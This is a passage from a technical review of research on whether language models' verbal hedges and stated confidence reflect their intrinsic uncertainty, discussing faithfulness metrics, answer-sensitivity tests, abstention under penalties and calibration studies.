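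Random error in the stated confidence cannot explain this. The same 20 models rated their confidence on a second sample of general-knowledge questions, and their AUROCs on the two samples correlated at 0.88. The keep-or-withdraw results are noisier, as the tests on half the questions showed, and that noise would weaken any correlation. The two tests also used different questions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the way of asking.

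The way a prompt asks for confidence can change the results greatly, even when the questions stay the same. Cacioli reanalysed data that Yang and colleagues released in 2024, covering 11 older models, ten sets of questions and 17 ways of asking for confidence. With a cut point of 90, the share of Invalid results ranged from 19% to 60% across prompts.

DeepSeek-R1 gave conflicting signals about the same answer. In the main test, it withdrew 428 of its 452 answers but bet on 171 of the withdrawn answers being right. It kept the other 24, all of which were right, but bet on only six of them.

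## Whether hedges follow the model's own uncertainty

Hedges in prose are harder to test than confidence stated as a number, because researchers first have to convert words like "probably" into numbers. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed a way to do this and to compare the result with the model's intrinsic confidence. They use the term "faithfulness" for the agreement between the two. A faithful model hedges when repeated attempts at a question give conflicting answers and sounds sure when the answers agree.

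Scoring a response takes four steps:

1. A second language model, the judge, splits the response into claims. A response that calls Barack Obama a politician and adds that he was probably born in 1961 contains two.
2. The judge rates the decisiveness of each claim from 0 to 1. This is the probability that a reader would give the claim on the strength of the wording alone.
3. The model under test answers the question again, usually 20 times. Its intrinsic confidence in a claim is the share of these answers that do not contradict it.
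4. The score is one minus the average gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence:

Faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisiveness_i − confidence_i|

Here n is the number of claims. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, give four examples from GPT-4o mini, each with a single claim.

| Question | Answer | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of *The Wars* | "Timothy Findley" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
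| Screenwriter of *Partner* | "Uncertain, but maybe Kumaar" | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Producer of *Yuva* | "A.R. Rahman" | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Author of *The New Troy* | The author is uncertain | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

The *Partner* answer is wrong but faithful, because the model's other attempts gave many different names. The *Yuva* answer is wrong and is worded much too confidently. The last row shows a weakness in the method. All of GPT-4o mini's attempts described the author as uncertain or unknown, but the scoring treated this agreement as complete confidence, so the answer got the lowest score of the four.

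### What a formula would score

Average faithfulness depends heavily on how easy the questions are. If a model always sounds completely sure, its average faithfulness equals its average intrinsic confidence, which might be 0.9 on easy questions. Yona and colleagues therefore use a second measure, conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten levels of intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each level, and average the ten results, so every level counts equally, however few answers it contains.

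This makes it possible to calculate what a purely formulaic model would earn. Suppose that every answer has the same decisiveness d, while intrinsic confidence v is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The gap is |d − v|. Its average is d²/2 from the values of v below d, plus (1 − d)²/2 from those above. So

cMFG = 1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2

which is the same as 0.75 − (d − 0.5)². The table applies this formula and adds some strategies in which decisiveness varies.

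| Strategy | cMFG | Correlation with intrinsic confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Always sounds completely sure (d = 1) | 0.50 | none, because d never varies |
| Always sounds 80% sure | 0.66 | none |
| Always sounds half-sure | 0.75 | none |
| Completely sure or completely unsure, by coin toss | 0.50 | 0 |
| Any level from 0 to 1, at random | 0.67 | 0 |
| Decisiveness is 0.8 + 0.2v | 0.60 | 1 |
| Decisiveness is 1 − v | 0.50 | −1 |

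A model that always sounds half-sure scores higher than one whose expressed confidence rises and falls perfectly with its intrinsic confidence but stays between 0.8 and 1. A model whose expressed confidence is the exact reverse of its intrinsic confidence scores the same as one that never hedges.

Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the baseline for two strategies that ignore confidence: always answering decisively, and answering at a random level of decisiveness. This is right for always answering decisively, but random decisiveness scores 0.5 only if the model picks between the two extremes. If it draws levels evenly from the whole range, it scores two thirds. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a 2026 review by Yona, Geva and Matias, also equates 0.5 with decisiveness that is independent of confidence, but such strategies can score anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75. The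 review reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models, so formulaic hedging could produce every score in that range. To show that hedges follow intrinsic confidence, a study also needs to measure the correlation between the two within each subject, so that differences between easy and hard subjects don't create it.

The 2024 results fit the derivation. Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions. With a plain prompt, the models did not hedge and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. The small excess over 0.50 may come from missing confidence levels, since a model that always sounds sure would get 0.55 if the lowest level were empty. When the prompt asked for hedges on uncertain answers, the best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure people and works. A model that always sounded 72% sure would get the same score. The researchers'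 plots of decisiveness against confidence are better evidence of unfaithful hedging than the scores are. They cover two of the best combinations of model and prompt, and show only a weak correlation.

### A prompt that raises the score

Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, with 1,000 questions from each dataset. The topics included general knowledge, science, mathematics and questions with no answer. With plain prompts, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The researchers then tried four ways of asking for uncertainty, such as telling the model to hedge as a human would. With the best of these prompts for each dataset, the averages only reached 0.50 to 0.62, and no wording was best for every model.

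The paper's remedy, also called MetaFaith, is a set of instructions written by another language model. The main version describes the model as having an accurate sense of its own certainty and lists 17 hedges with a probability for each, such as 0.87 for "highly likely" and 0.69 for "probably". The 14 models tested with it averaged between 0.63 and 0.69, up from between 0.39 and 0.60 with a simple request to hedge.

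By the formula above, a model that always sounded between 75% and 85% sure would score 0.63 to 0.69, so the gain could come from a general shift towards caution. An additional experiment on one dataset partly supports this. When the researchers removed the statements about self-knowledge but kept the list of hedges, four models still achieved between half and four fifths of the improvement. The list could help a model match its wording to its confidence, or it could just encourage more hedging, and cMFG doesn't distinguish between the two.

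If every level of confidence contains answers, cMFG also can't fall below about 0.2, even for a model that always chooses the worst possible wording. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 on a task of spotting false statements, and OLMo 2 7B scored 0.08 on a set of mathematical word problems. Some levels must therefore have been empty, so these scores depend on which levels remained and on whether the empty ones counted as zero. Gemini's overall average rose from 0.53 to 0.65 with MetaFaith, and more than half of that rise came from the false-statement task, where its score went from 0.00 to 0.68.

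Three graduate students compared 120 pairs of answer sets, each set containing three answers to the same question, and preferred the MetaFaith version 83% of the time. Seeing three answers let them notice when a model contradicted itself, so they could judge more than tone. But they would also have chosen MetaFaith if they just liked hedges that sounded more informative.

The study reports mostly weak correlations between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, and for 14 of the 16 models they are not statistically significant. However, these correlations compare averages for whole datasets, so they cannot show whether a model's hedges distinguish one item from another.

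### How well judges read hedges

A judge that misreads hedges could make a faithful model look unfaithful. Liu and colleagues tested for this by inserting hedges into 300 short answers and comparing the judge's ratings with the average rating that people had given each hedge in a survey. The correlation was 0.67, and it was 0.68 on 800 longer texts that people had rated directly. The scoring method from the 2024 study reached only 0.21 on the short answers, so judging error may explain part of the weak relationship in that study's plots.

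Random errors of this size weaken a measured correlation but don't eliminate it. If a judge's ratings correlate at 0.67 with human ratings, a true correlation of 0.6 between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence would be measured as about 0.4.

The judge may also do worse on unfamiliar hedges than these figures suggest. Its instructions include sample ratings for "little chance", "we doubt", "probably" and "about even" that match the survey's averages almost exactly. The validation with 300 answers uses the same survey. The list of hedges in the MetaFaith prompt does too, so the prompt gives models the same scale that the judge uses. A model could become more faithful by this measure just by adopting the judge's vocabulary.

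The survey covers only 18 expressions. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger collection. Four language models wrote answers to 200 questions at five levels of confidence, and online workers rated 10,000 of these answers from 0 to 100, with five ratings for each. The researchers then discarded ratings far from the average that reliable workers gave for the same level, and kept only the 1,622 answers that still had at least three ratings.

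On those answers, GPT-5 with the 2024 scoring instructions had a typical error of about 17 points. A simpler instruction reduced this to about 14, and a small model trained on human ratings had an error of only 7. The small model also costs almost nothing to run. But its advantage depends on unusually consistent ratings, because the filtering removed much of the disagreement between readers. No judge can recover a single correct value for a phrase that readers understand very differently. Tao and colleagues note, for example, that 30% and 70% would both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

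Estimating intrinsic confidence from twenty repeated answers gives a typical error of about 9 points, in addition to the judging error of 17 points. If these errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, even a perfectly faithful model would score a cMFG of roughly 0.85, only 0.10 more than a model that always sounds half-sure.

### Letting each model define its own hedges

Models may use hedges consistently but with different meanings than people give them. If a model used "perhaps" only when it was 90% sure, a judge would mark it as unfaithful, but a reader who knew this habit could interpret the word correctly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility on 11 datasets and 13 models, ranging from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

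The researchers instructed the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each hedge, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over all the sentences that contained it. If sentences with "I think" had intrinsic confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the value of "I think" for that model and dataset would be 0.8. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category, and included only expressions that a model had produced at least ten times.

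If a model chose its hedges at random, every hedge would have about the same value within a dataset, the model's average confidence there. That average would be higher on easy datasets than on hard ones. The hedges would also have no stable order, so "probably" might rank above "possibly" on one dataset and below it on the next.

Within a dataset, different hedges had similar values, with a standard deviation of 8% to 29% of the mean, depending on the model, although intrinsic confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1. The values also changed between datasets. When a hedge's value was used to predict the intrinsic confidence of new sentences, the average error was 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on others. For eight of the 13 models, a hedge's value had a correlation of 0.60 or higher with the model's accuracy on the dataset, so the same hedge tended to go with higher confidence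 on easy datasets than on hard ones.

The order of the hedges, however, seemed stable. Rank correlations between datasets were at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models, which random choice would not produce. Liu and Cohan then left out the sentences without a hedge and recalculated the correlations.

| Model | Rank correlation with unhedged sentences | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
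| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Much of the stability came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. If unhedged sentences always rank highest and the hedges below them are in random order, the expected rank correlation between two such rankings of k categories is 3/(k + 1), or 0.50 for four hedges plus the unhedged category. A model can therefore appear to have a stable scale of hedges when it only distinguishes hedged sentences from unhedged ones.

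A model with only two settings can still be content-sensitive, as model B is in the 100-question example. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that a hedge indicates lower intrinsic confidence in most of these models, but that a reader learns little from whether the model wrote "probably" or "possibly". Qwen3-1.7B is an exception, and the remaining correlations for the other models are positive.

Liu and Cohan also gave four of the models a MetaFaith-type prompt. The relative spread of the hedge values fell for all four, for instance from 29% to 13% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 17% to 12% for Qwen3-32B. This type of prompt improves faithfulness as judges measure it, but here it made the hedges harder to tell apart by the model's own confidence, as one would expect if the prompt mainly makes the model sound more cautious.

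### Confidence compared item by item

None of these results gives a correlation for individual items. Zhang and colleagues calculated one for 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, but for stated confidence rather than hedges in prose. On eight tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. They compared this rating with the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. This measure needs no judge or repeated samples.

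The average correlation across items between the models' stated confidence and their internal probabilities was 0.135, so stated confidence accounted for about 2% of the variation in those probabilities. When the researchers compared averages for each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation was 0.48. Stated confidence therefore tended to be higher for models and tasks with higher internal probabilities, but it was a poor indicator of which answers a given model was less sure of.

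Many of the models came in two versions, a base model trained only to predict text and an instruction-tuned model trained further to follow requests.

| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across items | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between stated and internal confidence | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

Instruction-tuned models were clearly more overconfident than base models. Their item-level correlation was slightly higher, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054). Across the averages for whole settings, however, the correlation was 0.26 for base models and practically zero for instruction-tuned ones. Using those averages to judge item sensitivity would wrongly suggest that instruction tuning had eliminated it.

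Correlations can be low even when the stated confidence is not at fault. Instruction-tuned models often assigned nearly 100% probability to their chosen option, which left little variation for any rating to follow. Zhang and colleagues also found that more varied ratings had a higher correlation with the internal probabilities but were further from them. The cMFG also measures distance, so a change that makes expressed doubt more sensitive to the item can lower the score.

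### Whether agreement between samples measures belief

All the scores for hedges depend on the assumption that agreement between repeated answers shows how sure the model is, but there are practical reasons to doubt this. *The New Troy* shows that repeated admissions of ignorance can count as confidence. How the answers are produced also matters. Liu and colleagues report that they obtained their 20 extra responses by beam search, which looks for the most probable wordings instead of drawing them at random. A wording that the model would use 90% of the time can then count the same as one it would use 1% of the time, so the share of matching responses need not equal the model's chance of giving the same answer again.

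Other measures of intrinsic confidence gave different results. When asked to hedge on the questions about obscure people and works, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.59 with agreement between responses, 0.07 with the probability it assigned to its answer being true, and 0.15 with a stated percentage. The two lowest scores again point to empty confidence levels, so they are not good estimates of faithfulness, but they show that the choice of measure can decide the result. The researchers chose agreement partly because the alternatives matched the wording of the answers poorly. That choice should have favoured the models, which makes their low scores harder to dismiss.

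A deeper objection is that a model is perfectly faithful if it repeats the same false answer in confident language. In their 2026 review, Yona and colleagues accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes". They argue that models may lack the information to separate all their errors from their right answers. In a simulation with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71, a model had to withhold 52% of its right answers to reduce its errors to 5% by staying silent. Faithfulness requires less, because a model only needs to report how settled its own answer is.

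This is an advantage when judging whether doubt is formulaic, because failing to hedge on a self-consistent error is only weak evidence that a model hedges by formula. But the review also treats intrinsic confidence as something the model could always detect and report. That is plausible for a short answer, but less so when a model reasons at length and may be nearly certain of a different conclusion on each attempt.

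Faithfulness is open to the same shortcuts as correctness. The review warns that a model could learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name. The model's answers to such questions are probably less settled, so this habit would raise both cMFG and the correlation.

Comparing hedges with correctness avoids the problems of sampling. Tao and colleagues did this for ten models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, using a converter they had trained to turn hedges into numbers. The average AUROC was 0.56 with a plain prompt and 0.68 when the prompt included an instruction to hedge if uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 0.62 to 0.82, while its stated percentages had an AUROC of only 0.49. GPT-5 hardly changed, going from 0.50 to 0.53.

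Hedges can therefore be quite informative about individual items, at least in some models and when the model is asked to hedge. The figures somewhat overstate how informative they are, because the researchers counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence. A refusal is never a correct answer, so every refusal raises the AUROC, and a model that declines hard questions can score well even if the hedges in its answers are uninformative.

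## Changing the question, the answer or the request

A model's expressed uncertainty can correlate with its errors because both depend on something else, such as the subject of the question or a rare name in it. Experiments can rule out such causes by changing one thing at a time. Content-sensitive uncertainty should vary with the difficulty of the question and with the answer, but not with the wording alone.

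| What changes | Content-sensitive doubt | Formulaic doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The answer being rated | Is greater for less plausible answers | Stays the same |
| The wording of the request, or who appears to have given the answer | Stays the same | May shift |
| The question, which keeps its form but becomes harder or unanswerable | Increases | Stays the same or follows surface features |
| The penalty for a wrong answer | Stays the same, but the model withholds more of its doubtful answers | Has no bearing on which answers the model withholds |

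A model that always states 90% passes every test in which its stated uncertainty should stay the same, and one that picks numbers at random passes every test in which it should change. A model therefore has to pass both kinds of test for the result to be convincing.

### A different answer to the same question

Someone who is sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia should be equally sure that Sydney is not. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested whether models' stated confidence depends on the answer in this way. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B up to 30 different answers to each trivia question, all sampled from the model itself, or the four options of each multiple-choice question. For every answer, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to each possible confidence rating, such as the digits 0 to 9. They then compared the ratings for each pair of answers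 using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P / M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q / M), with M = (P + Q) / 2

P and Q are the probability distributions of the ratings for the two answers. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they do not overlap. Most values were near zero, and many were below 0.1, the researchers' threshold for calling two sets of ratings similar. They call this failure to take the answer into account "answer-independence".

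The test somewhat exaggerates the problem. Suppose a model gives one answer the top rating 90% of the time and another answer the top rating 50% of the time, and gives both the same lower rating otherwise. The divergence is only about 0.10, although the difference would matter to a reader. The researchers also chose answers that differed in content, whether or not they were right. Four options make six pairs, three of which contain only wrong answers. A model that knows the right option should rate the wrong ones alike, so half of its divergences would be near zero even with perfect judgement.

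A second experiment avoids both problems. The researchers replaced the answer with meaningless padding and asked for a confidence rating again. Llama 3.1 on trivia and Mistral 7B on logic questions still gave mostly high ratings with no answer to rate. Padding is very unusual input, so the high ratings might partly be a default for text the models can't interpret.

Confidence that does not depend on the answer can still follow the difficulty of the question, as in the simulation by Xia and colleagues. *CALIBER* distinguishes confidence stated before a model starts reasoning, which can only estimate whether the model will solve the problem, from confidence stated afterwards, which should assess the particular answer. A model might give the first kind when asked for the second. If the confidence of the models in *ADVICE* had followed difficulty closely, their AUROCs would have been higher than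 the 0.50 to 0.56 they had across all three sets of questions.

Seo, Lim and Kim then trained the models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, so that the ratings had to differ. AUROC on trivia rose from 0.52–0.56 to 0.75–0.77. The training also taught the models to rate right answers higher than wrong ones, so the improvement does not prove that the models had failed earlier because they ignored the answer.

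Xia and colleagues measured how confidence depends on the answer in 11 models, including GPT-4o. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. Their stability score is one minus the standard deviation of confidence within the largest group. Their sensitivity score is the average gap in confidence between the largest and smallest groups, minus the average gap within the largest group. If a model rates every "Canberra" at 90% and every "Sydney" at 60%, its stability is 1 and its sensitivity is 0.30.

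The table shows average results on PopQA, a set of factual questions that covers many obscure subjects. It also includes two rules from the researchers' simulation. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether an answer is correct.

| Confidence signal | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| P(True) | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.94 | 0.20 |
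| Simulated: one value per question, whatever the answer | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Simulated: 0 or 1, drawn at random for each answer | 0.72 | 0.18 |

Stated confidence differed by only about 7 points more between different answers than between versions of the same answer, and by 3 points more on science questions. The random rule scored higher, at 0.18, which shows that a high sensitivity score means little without stability. P(True) did well on both sensitivity and stability, so the models had information about their answers that their stated numbers barely reflected.

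The sensitivity score does not measure direction, so a model that was more confident in the less plausible answer would score just as high. The score also does not show that stated confidence is completely independent of the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) concludes from internal activations that the stated number reflects how well the answer fits the question, which would be consistent with a weak dependence on the answer.

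### The same answer from the model or the user

A model's confidence in an answer should not depend on who wrote it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this with six open-weight models and MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. They placed each option in turn in either the model's own message or the user's message, then asked how confident the model was in that option.

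| Way of asking | Average increase when the answer appears as the model's own, six models | Increase for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 points | 8 points |
| A percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| Seven labels, from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 22 points |

The effect varied widely between models. The effect on stated percentages was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. It also appeared on mathematical word problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would predict the opposite effect.

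However, one request asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and their introductory sentences also differed, so some of the increase may come from the wording. A model's confidence in answers from its own messages could also be a reasonable inference rather than an empty habit, because it normally writes the answers to which it assigns the highest probability. The inference was wrong in this experiment because the researchers had inserted the answers.

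Asking about every option also tests consistency without an answer key. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on how the model was asked, the average total was between 198% and 315% (79% per option) when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. But a total of 100% would not prove that confidence depends on the answer, since a model that gave every option 25% would also reach it.

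*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) added up a model's confidence in ten competing claims about each question, after adjusting for claims that overlapped. Models were more suggestible, meaning more likely to accept competing claims, where their accuracy was low. A fixed habit of giving high numbers should inflate the totals equally on every question, so this is evidence that the inflation depends partly on what the model knows. Adding up confidence over several answers can reveal doubt that a single rating hides, although the total also exceeded 100% on many questions that the model got right.

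Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the model's answer into a user message before asking for confidence, because this improves calibration. Much of the improvement comes from the design of the test. Only one in four of the rated options is right, so almost any general reduction in confidence brings it closer to accuracy. Calibration error fell by almost as much as average confidence (0.179 and 0.181 for percentages, 0.261 and 0.268 for labels), as it would if the model had simply lowered its confidence uniformly.

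### A different request about the same answer

The next test changes how the researcher asks for confidence. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen2.5 models about 500 questions from each of six sets, in three ways:

- as a whole number from 0 to 100
- as one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- as a choice to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass

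Two requests would count as measuring the same thing only if their rank correlation was at least 0.60, a threshold set before the experiment. All three correlations were far lower: 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and the decision to answer, and −0.069 between numbers and that decision.

Under the scoring rule, a model with a chance c of being right has an expected score of c − 2(1 − c) if it answers. This is positive when c is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should always answer. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they stated a confidence of 90 or more.

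Low variation in the stated numbers could also have reduced the correlations, because 13,121 of the 15,000 were 90 or more. If the models had passed on every question they rated below 90, the correlation between a rating of at least 90 and a decision to answer would have been about 0.5. The lack of variation could therefore explain why the result missed 0.60, but not why it was slightly negative. The researchers pooled all the models and question sets, so differences between them may have contributed. Small models may also apply the scoring rule less reliably than large ones.

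Milder changes in wording had almost no effect on stated confidence in experiments by Xia and colleagues. They used ten versions of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared the confidence ratings when the answers had the same meaning. Stated confidence had a robustness score of 0.98 or 0.99 on the science questions and PopQA, which corresponds to an average standard deviation of 1 or 2 points. But these ratings hardly vary in the first place, which makes a high score easy to get. The experiments also changed only the instruction to answer, whereas the Qwen2.5 models gave conflicting signals when the way of expressing confidence changed.

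Some changes that are irrelevant to the answer still affect stated confidence. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found that Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o shifted their confidence in stereotyped ways when told to answer as an expert, a layperson, or someone of a particular race, gender or age, although their accuracy stayed the same. A model asked to play a layperson may reasonably sound less sure as part of the role, but its stated confidence then describes the character and is useless for judging the answer.

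Stated confidence can also change with the length of a conversation. In the dialogues studied in *Not One Belief* (2026), it moved mainly in one model, Qwen2.5 7B, and followed the number of turns instead of the evidence. P(True) was steadier. It barely changed when the user repeated the question or agreed with the answer, but it did change when the user contradicted the answer with a false alternative. Some response to disagreement may be justified, because another person's view can be evidence. A better test would compare contradictions supported by evidence with unsupported ones.

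As in Cacioli's comparison of two ways of asking, failing one of these tests does not show that a model's confidence is formulaic under every request.

### Paired questions

Comparing easy and hard questions is difficult because they usually also differ in subject, length and vocabulary. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) uses pairs of short puzzles that avoid most of these differences. In one pair, a stamp is hidden in a yellow, white or black case, and the model must rate its confidence from 1 to 5 about whether the stamp is in the yellow one. One version rules out the white and black cases, so the answer is certainly yes. The other version rules out only the black case, which leaves two possibilities.

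A content-sensitive model should give a 5 in the first version and a much lower rating in the second. But the first version is also slightly longer and contains two clues instead of one, so a model could pass by counting clues. Adding a useless clue to the second version, such as the colour of the room's walls, would test for this. The ratings should stay low because the new clue doesn't help to locate the stamp.

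Factual questions are harder to pair because a question that is easy for people may be hard for a particular model. Researchers can measure how often the model gets each question right, then match questions on subject, format and length. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found that, on ordinary sets of questions, the confidence of its three models changed less with difficulty than people's confidence does. People tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, so even human confidence changes less than it should.

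### Invented and unanswerable questions

Asking a model about something that does not exist is like including a bogus item in a survey. No specific answer can be right, so the model should decline to answer or say that it cannot find the thing. Questions with a missing detail or a false assumption work similarly.

A model may decline questions about invented names only because the names are unfamiliar, so a high refusal rate on them is not enough for a pass. Suppose two models are asked which country a place is in. The table shows how often each model declines to answer. For each model, the real places are limited to those it locates correctly when forced to answer.

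| | Invented villages | Obscure real villages | Well-known towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90% | 85% | 5% |
| Model D | 90% | 20% | 5% |

The two models look equally good on the invented villages. But Model C declines almost as often when it can answer correctly, so its expressions of uncertainty depend mostly on how unfamiliar the name is. Model D distinguishes unusual names from places it has no information about. Without the middle column, a formulaic response to rare names would pass the test.

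Models have often failed even the simpler version of this test. In 2025, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues released AbstentionBench, which covers 20 datasets with unknown answers, false premises, missing details and other reasons to abstain. They tested 20 models and found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. That result could reflect a stronger tendency to answer, a reduced ability to detect unanswerable questions, or both. Comparing a model's reasoning with its final answer could help separate these explanations, because a model might identify the problem in its reasoning and still answer.

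Researchers can also reverse the test by suggesting that some questions have no answer when all of them do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used such a prompt for a different purpose. The researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four answer choices, and it got 63.7% right. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain, and told the model that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

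GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. Assuming it would otherwise have repeated its earlier answers, it withheld about 63% of the wrong ones and 53% of the right ones. The difference of 0.10 indicates low item sensitivity, so the warning probably caused most of the abstentions.

However, GPT-4o's abstentions were somewhat selective. The rescaled probability it had assigned to its earlier answer predicted them much better than the question's difficulty or features of its wording did. A formula based only on the wording would not produce this result, but the researchers summarized each question's wording with just ten numbers, which may have missed some patterns.

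### A higher price for mistakes

If a model's expressed doubt reflects its chance of being wrong, the model should be able to use it when deciding whether to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by varying the penalty for mistakes. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one cost λ points, and abstaining scored zero. A model with confidence c should answer if

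c − λ(1 − c) ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The required confidence is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. To pass, a model should abstain more as the penalty rises, starting with the answers it is least sure of. Its stated confidence should stay the same, because the penalty doesn't change the chance that an answer is right.

The models' stated confidence stayed almost the same, but so did their rate of abstention. They answered nearly every question even when the penalty was 100. The table gives results for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are normalised for the size of the penalty.

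| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the model's own confidence | Score with actual decisions | Score if its confidence had decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

A model can raise its share of fitting decisions by overstating its confidence. If it always answers, it follows the rule whenever its stated confidence is above the required level, so stating 100% every time would give it a perfect share. GPT-5 nano looks inconsistent partly because it expressed more doubt.

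All ten models would have scored better if software had applied the rule to their stated confidence. But most answers were wrong, so withholding answers at random would also have reduced the losses, and the improvement does not show that the models stated lower confidence when they were wrong. Abstaining on every question would have scored zero, which is higher than any of the ten models scored even with the rule.

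Unclear instructions are unlikely to explain the failure, because it made almost no difference when the researchers also told the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer. The models may not have worked out the required confidence from the penalty, or they may have learned to answer test questions whatever the prompt said about scoring.

*Causal Evidence* stated the required confidence in the prompt, so GPT-4o didn't have to work it out. The model had to answer if it was more than T% confident and abstain otherwise, with T ranging from 0 to 100. It abstained more often as T rose. At any given T, it abstained less often on questions for which its earlier answer had a high probability. It was much too cautious. At 80% confidence, it should have answered whenever T was below 80, but it was already as likely to abstain as to answer when T was about 46.

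This success depended on the prompt's wording for at least one model. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold T reached 80. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100. This choice made it likely that the threshold would have an effect, but did not guarantee that Gemma would abstain on its most doubtful answers, though it tended to do so in the main experiment.

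The study also altered Gemma's internal activations while it decided whether to answer. Pushing them from a low-confidence pattern to a high-confidence one reduced abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%. The study defined confidence here as the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the intervention may have directly changed Gemma's tendency to abstain without changing the probability it assigned to its answer being right.

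### Whether stated confidence predicts the decision

In the same study, verbal confidence predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers took token probabilities into account. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examined this relationship in eight models with a two-stage test. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told that it could later abstain. It was then given its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know".

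Stated confidence predicted whether the model would later keep or withdraw an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, which an estimate of correctness should predict. Across 46 combinations of model, question set and way of asking, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision to keep or withdraw an answer than for correctness. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

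Decisions to withdraw an answer were only weakly related to whether it was correct. With the standard prompt, all eight models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones on every question set, but by only 3 to 26 percentage points. A model can therefore act consistently on its stated doubt and still withdraw many correct answers.

Some of the 0.16 gap would arise even if stated confidence were only a rough estimate of correctness. If a model withdraws every answer with confidence below 70%, its confidence perfectly predicts which answers it withdraws. It predicts correctness less well, because some answers at 60% are right and some at 80% are wrong.

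To check for this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the four models that did not reason at length, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median AUROC 0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly expresses a readiness to stand by an answer, separate from the evidence that the answer is right.

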